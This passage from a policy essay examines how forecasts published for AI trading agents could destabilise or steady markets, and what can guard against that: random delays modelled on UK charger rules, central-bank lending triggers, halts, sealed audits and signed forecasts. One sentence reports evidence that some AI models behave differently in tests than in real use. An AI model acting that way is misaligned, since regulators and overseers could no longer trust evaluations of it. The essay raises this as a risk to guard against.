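A conditional forecast doesn't tell agents which average to expect, and evidence from AI agents suggests that this omission matters. The language models in Anand and colleagues' fund experiment had already worked out what such a forecast would have told them, but they still made different choices. If the forecaster also published how likely each condition was, agents would again have an ordinary forecast, which could help bring about the outcome it predicts.

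Conditional forecasts are also hard to estimate from past data. Suppose 1% of banks failed in years when few depositors withdrew their money. That rate may be low partly because depositors had stayed only at strong banks. If a forecast of 1% persuades depositors to stay at a weak bank, its chance of failure may be well above 1%. The forecaster needs to know what would happen if depositors changed their behaviour, which past records may not show.

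Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because only the forecast for the condition that occurs can be tested. If depositors run, nobody learns whether the bank would have survived without a run. A forecaster could be badly wrong about rare conditions for years without anyone noticing.

### Random delays

Britain's regulation of electric-car chargers offers a precedent for preventing devices from acting at the same time. The law requires chargers to be able to change when and how fast they charge in response to signals from a network. If a cheap electricity rate begins at midnight, many chargers could start in the same second.

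Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charger must by default wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its rate. It generates a new delay each time, to the nearest second. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable remotely. The owner can cancel the delay. The rule contains no statement of purpose, but the delay keeps chargers that react to the same price from switching at the same time.

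For example, 100,000 chargers that each draw 7 kilowatts would add 700 megawatts of demand at midnight. With random delays of up to 600 seconds, demand would rise by just over 1 megawatt per second. The chargers would all still respond to the price and use the same amount of electricity.

A similar delay for trading agents would reduce simultaneous trading even when the agents agree. In Kohli's simulation, spreading trades over five days reduced extreme selling by about a quarter. A delay would also leave time to correct a mistaken forecast. If orders were spread evenly over 30 minutes and the forecaster withdrew its forecast after 5 minutes, the agents could still cancel five sixths of the orders.

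But a driver loses almost nothing by waiting ten minutes for a cheap rate that lasts all night, whereas a trader who waits may get a much worse price. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) describes the extreme case, a crisis in which the first bank to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. If owners could cancel the delay, as drivers can, they would probably do so just when it was most needed.

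An exchange could remove the advantage of speed by collecting orders for a few minutes and trading them all at one price. But this might also make prices more likely to follow a meaningless announcement. In Duffy and Fisher's experiment, the market that worked this way was the only one where prices followed such an announcement every time.

The charger rule also exempts chargers from the delay while they are providing certain services that adjust their demand to help the grid. A similar rule for markets could exempt agents that have committed to buy when others sell.

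### Testing private agents before publishing

Danielsson and Uthemann propose linking authorities' AI systems directly to those of private firms. An authority could ask each firm's system how it would react to a shock or a policy, add up the answers, send the result back and ask again. Firms would not have to hand over their underlying data. The authority could look for the level of stress at which many systems would sell together, and for the policy most likely to prevent that selling.

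A forecaster could also use the same links to learn how agents would react to a forecast before publishing it. In the crop market, suppose the forecaster privately tests a forecast of 50 and learns that the price would be 25, then tests 45 and gets 32.5. The feedback slope is therefore −1.5. If the reaction is linear, the correct forecast is 40. Danielsson and Uthemann don't propose this use, but it follows from their design.

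The answers might not be reliable. Firms could gain by trading on a draft forecast or by giving answers that led to a forecast that favoured them. Breeden notes evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real situations. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves argue that AI is least reliable in crises, because each crisis differs from the past and nobody knows how governments and banks will respond.

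Danielsson and Uthemann also want authorities to record which AI systems firms use in each department, who supplies them and what data they were trained on. Authorities could train a shared model without exchanging confidential data by passing on only the model's parameters. These measures require money and skilled staff, and they expect most central banks to depend on outside suppliers. This dependence could give the authority's model the same blind spots as the agents it examines.

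### Stabilizing a market without a forecast

Danielsson and Uthemann propose a form of emergency lending that would work without a forecast. They argue that AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours, which is too fast for committees to respond. Central banks would therefore commit in advance to lend automatically once market indicators reached set levels.

Anand and colleagues' fund shows why this could work. Its investors have a reason to run because redemptions force the fund to sell assets at a loss. If a central bank lent the fund cash against those assets at no cost, investors who stayed would earn the same whatever the others did. They would only have to believe that the central bank would lend, instead of having to predict one another. If the fund's investments were too weak to repay investors even without forced sales, investors would still be right to leave.

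Such lending may encourage funds to take more risk. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest requiring collateral and lending less than the collateral is worth. This protects the central bank, but if the loan is too small, the fund must still sell some assets at a loss, which restores some of the reason to run. The trigger can also cause a common error, since a faulty indicator could release money at the wrong time or not at all.

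In June 2026, Breeden raised other options for simulations such as Project Logos to explore. One is to include public policy aims in agents' objectives. Another is a market-wide safeguard, like a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. Breeden presented these as questions, not as policies the Bank of England had adopted.

Changing agents' objectives could reduce overreliance on any public number, for instance by rewarding agents for judging a share's value as well as its next price. The closest evidence is Ouyang and Sui's prompt against extrapolation, which seems to have reduced overpricing when every agent received it. Firms would have little reason to adopt such objectives voluntarily, because an agent that behaves responsibly when others don't may lose money, as GPT-5 Mini did among trend-followers. Firms may also have a legal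 duty to put their clients' interests first.

An exchange can halt trading without estimating what a share is worth, so a halt is useful when the forecaster may be wrong. But it stops buyers as well as sellers, and agents that see a halt coming may sell early to avoid being trapped. When trading resumes, agents still have to guess what price the others expect, so a published estimate of value might help most then.

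Lending and halts therefore provide much of the stability in runs and crashes, but they don't correct a price that is steadily wrong. If all six agents forecast 80 for a share worth 60, the price stays near 79, which triggers neither measure. Only better objectives or a credible estimate of the share's value would address that error.

### Checking, withdrawing and authenticating a forecast

Somebody other than the forecaster has to check its record, but publishing a price forecast can move the price toward it and hide the error. The forecaster could therefore deposit some price forecasts with an auditor and reveal them only after the outcome. If the sealed forecast for a share is 70 and the agents expect 60, the price is 60 and the auditor can see the full error of 10. However, agents have no published forecast to anchor their expectations in those rounds.

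Testing a public AI model on past events can also exaggerate its skill, because it may have learned the answers in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models had answered them correctly with extreme confidence. Without those questions, Claude Sonnet's mean squared error rose from 0.161 to 0.212. Some of the flagged questions may have been easy rather than leaked, so leakage probably explains only part of that rise. An auditor can avoid the problem by using questions that nobody can answer yet.

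Danielsson and Uthemann argue in an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that when an AI decision disrupts a market, it may be impossible to tell whether the firm, its supplier, its executives or the model's developers are responsible. If the agents used a published forecast, the forecaster might be responsible too. The forecaster could at least keep the exact model and data behind every number, and firms could record which forecast each agent used. The firms' records would fill a gap, because none of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

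Withdrawing a wrong forecast takes more than publishing a correction, because agents may have stored the old number. Every forecast therefore needs an identifier and an expiry time, and agents need to check its status before each trade. The correction can also disturb the market. Suppose two of six agents follow a forecast of 70, the other four are trend-followers with a g of 1.3, and the price has settled at 68.7. If the forecaster corrects the forecast to 60, the price falls to 65.5 and then 60.9, but the trend-followers expect it to keep falling and push it to about 54.5 before it recovers. A forecaster might therefore want to coordinate large corrections with an exchange that can slow trading.

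Agents can verify a release with a digital signature. The forecaster signs each forecast with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it. The hackers who took over the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 could not have signed their false report without also obtaining the agency's secret key. Ordinary software should check the signature before the language model reads the forecast, because persuasive text could mislead the model. The signed message must also include a date, or someone could present an old forecast as new.

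A signature doesn't prove that every agent received the same number. Someone with the key could send 60 to some agents and 80 to others, and both messages would pass the check. A public log of all signed forecasts would expose the difference. But if someone tampered with the statistics behind a forecast, the forecaster would sign the wrong number and every agent would accept it as real, because neither the signature nor the log can detect false data.
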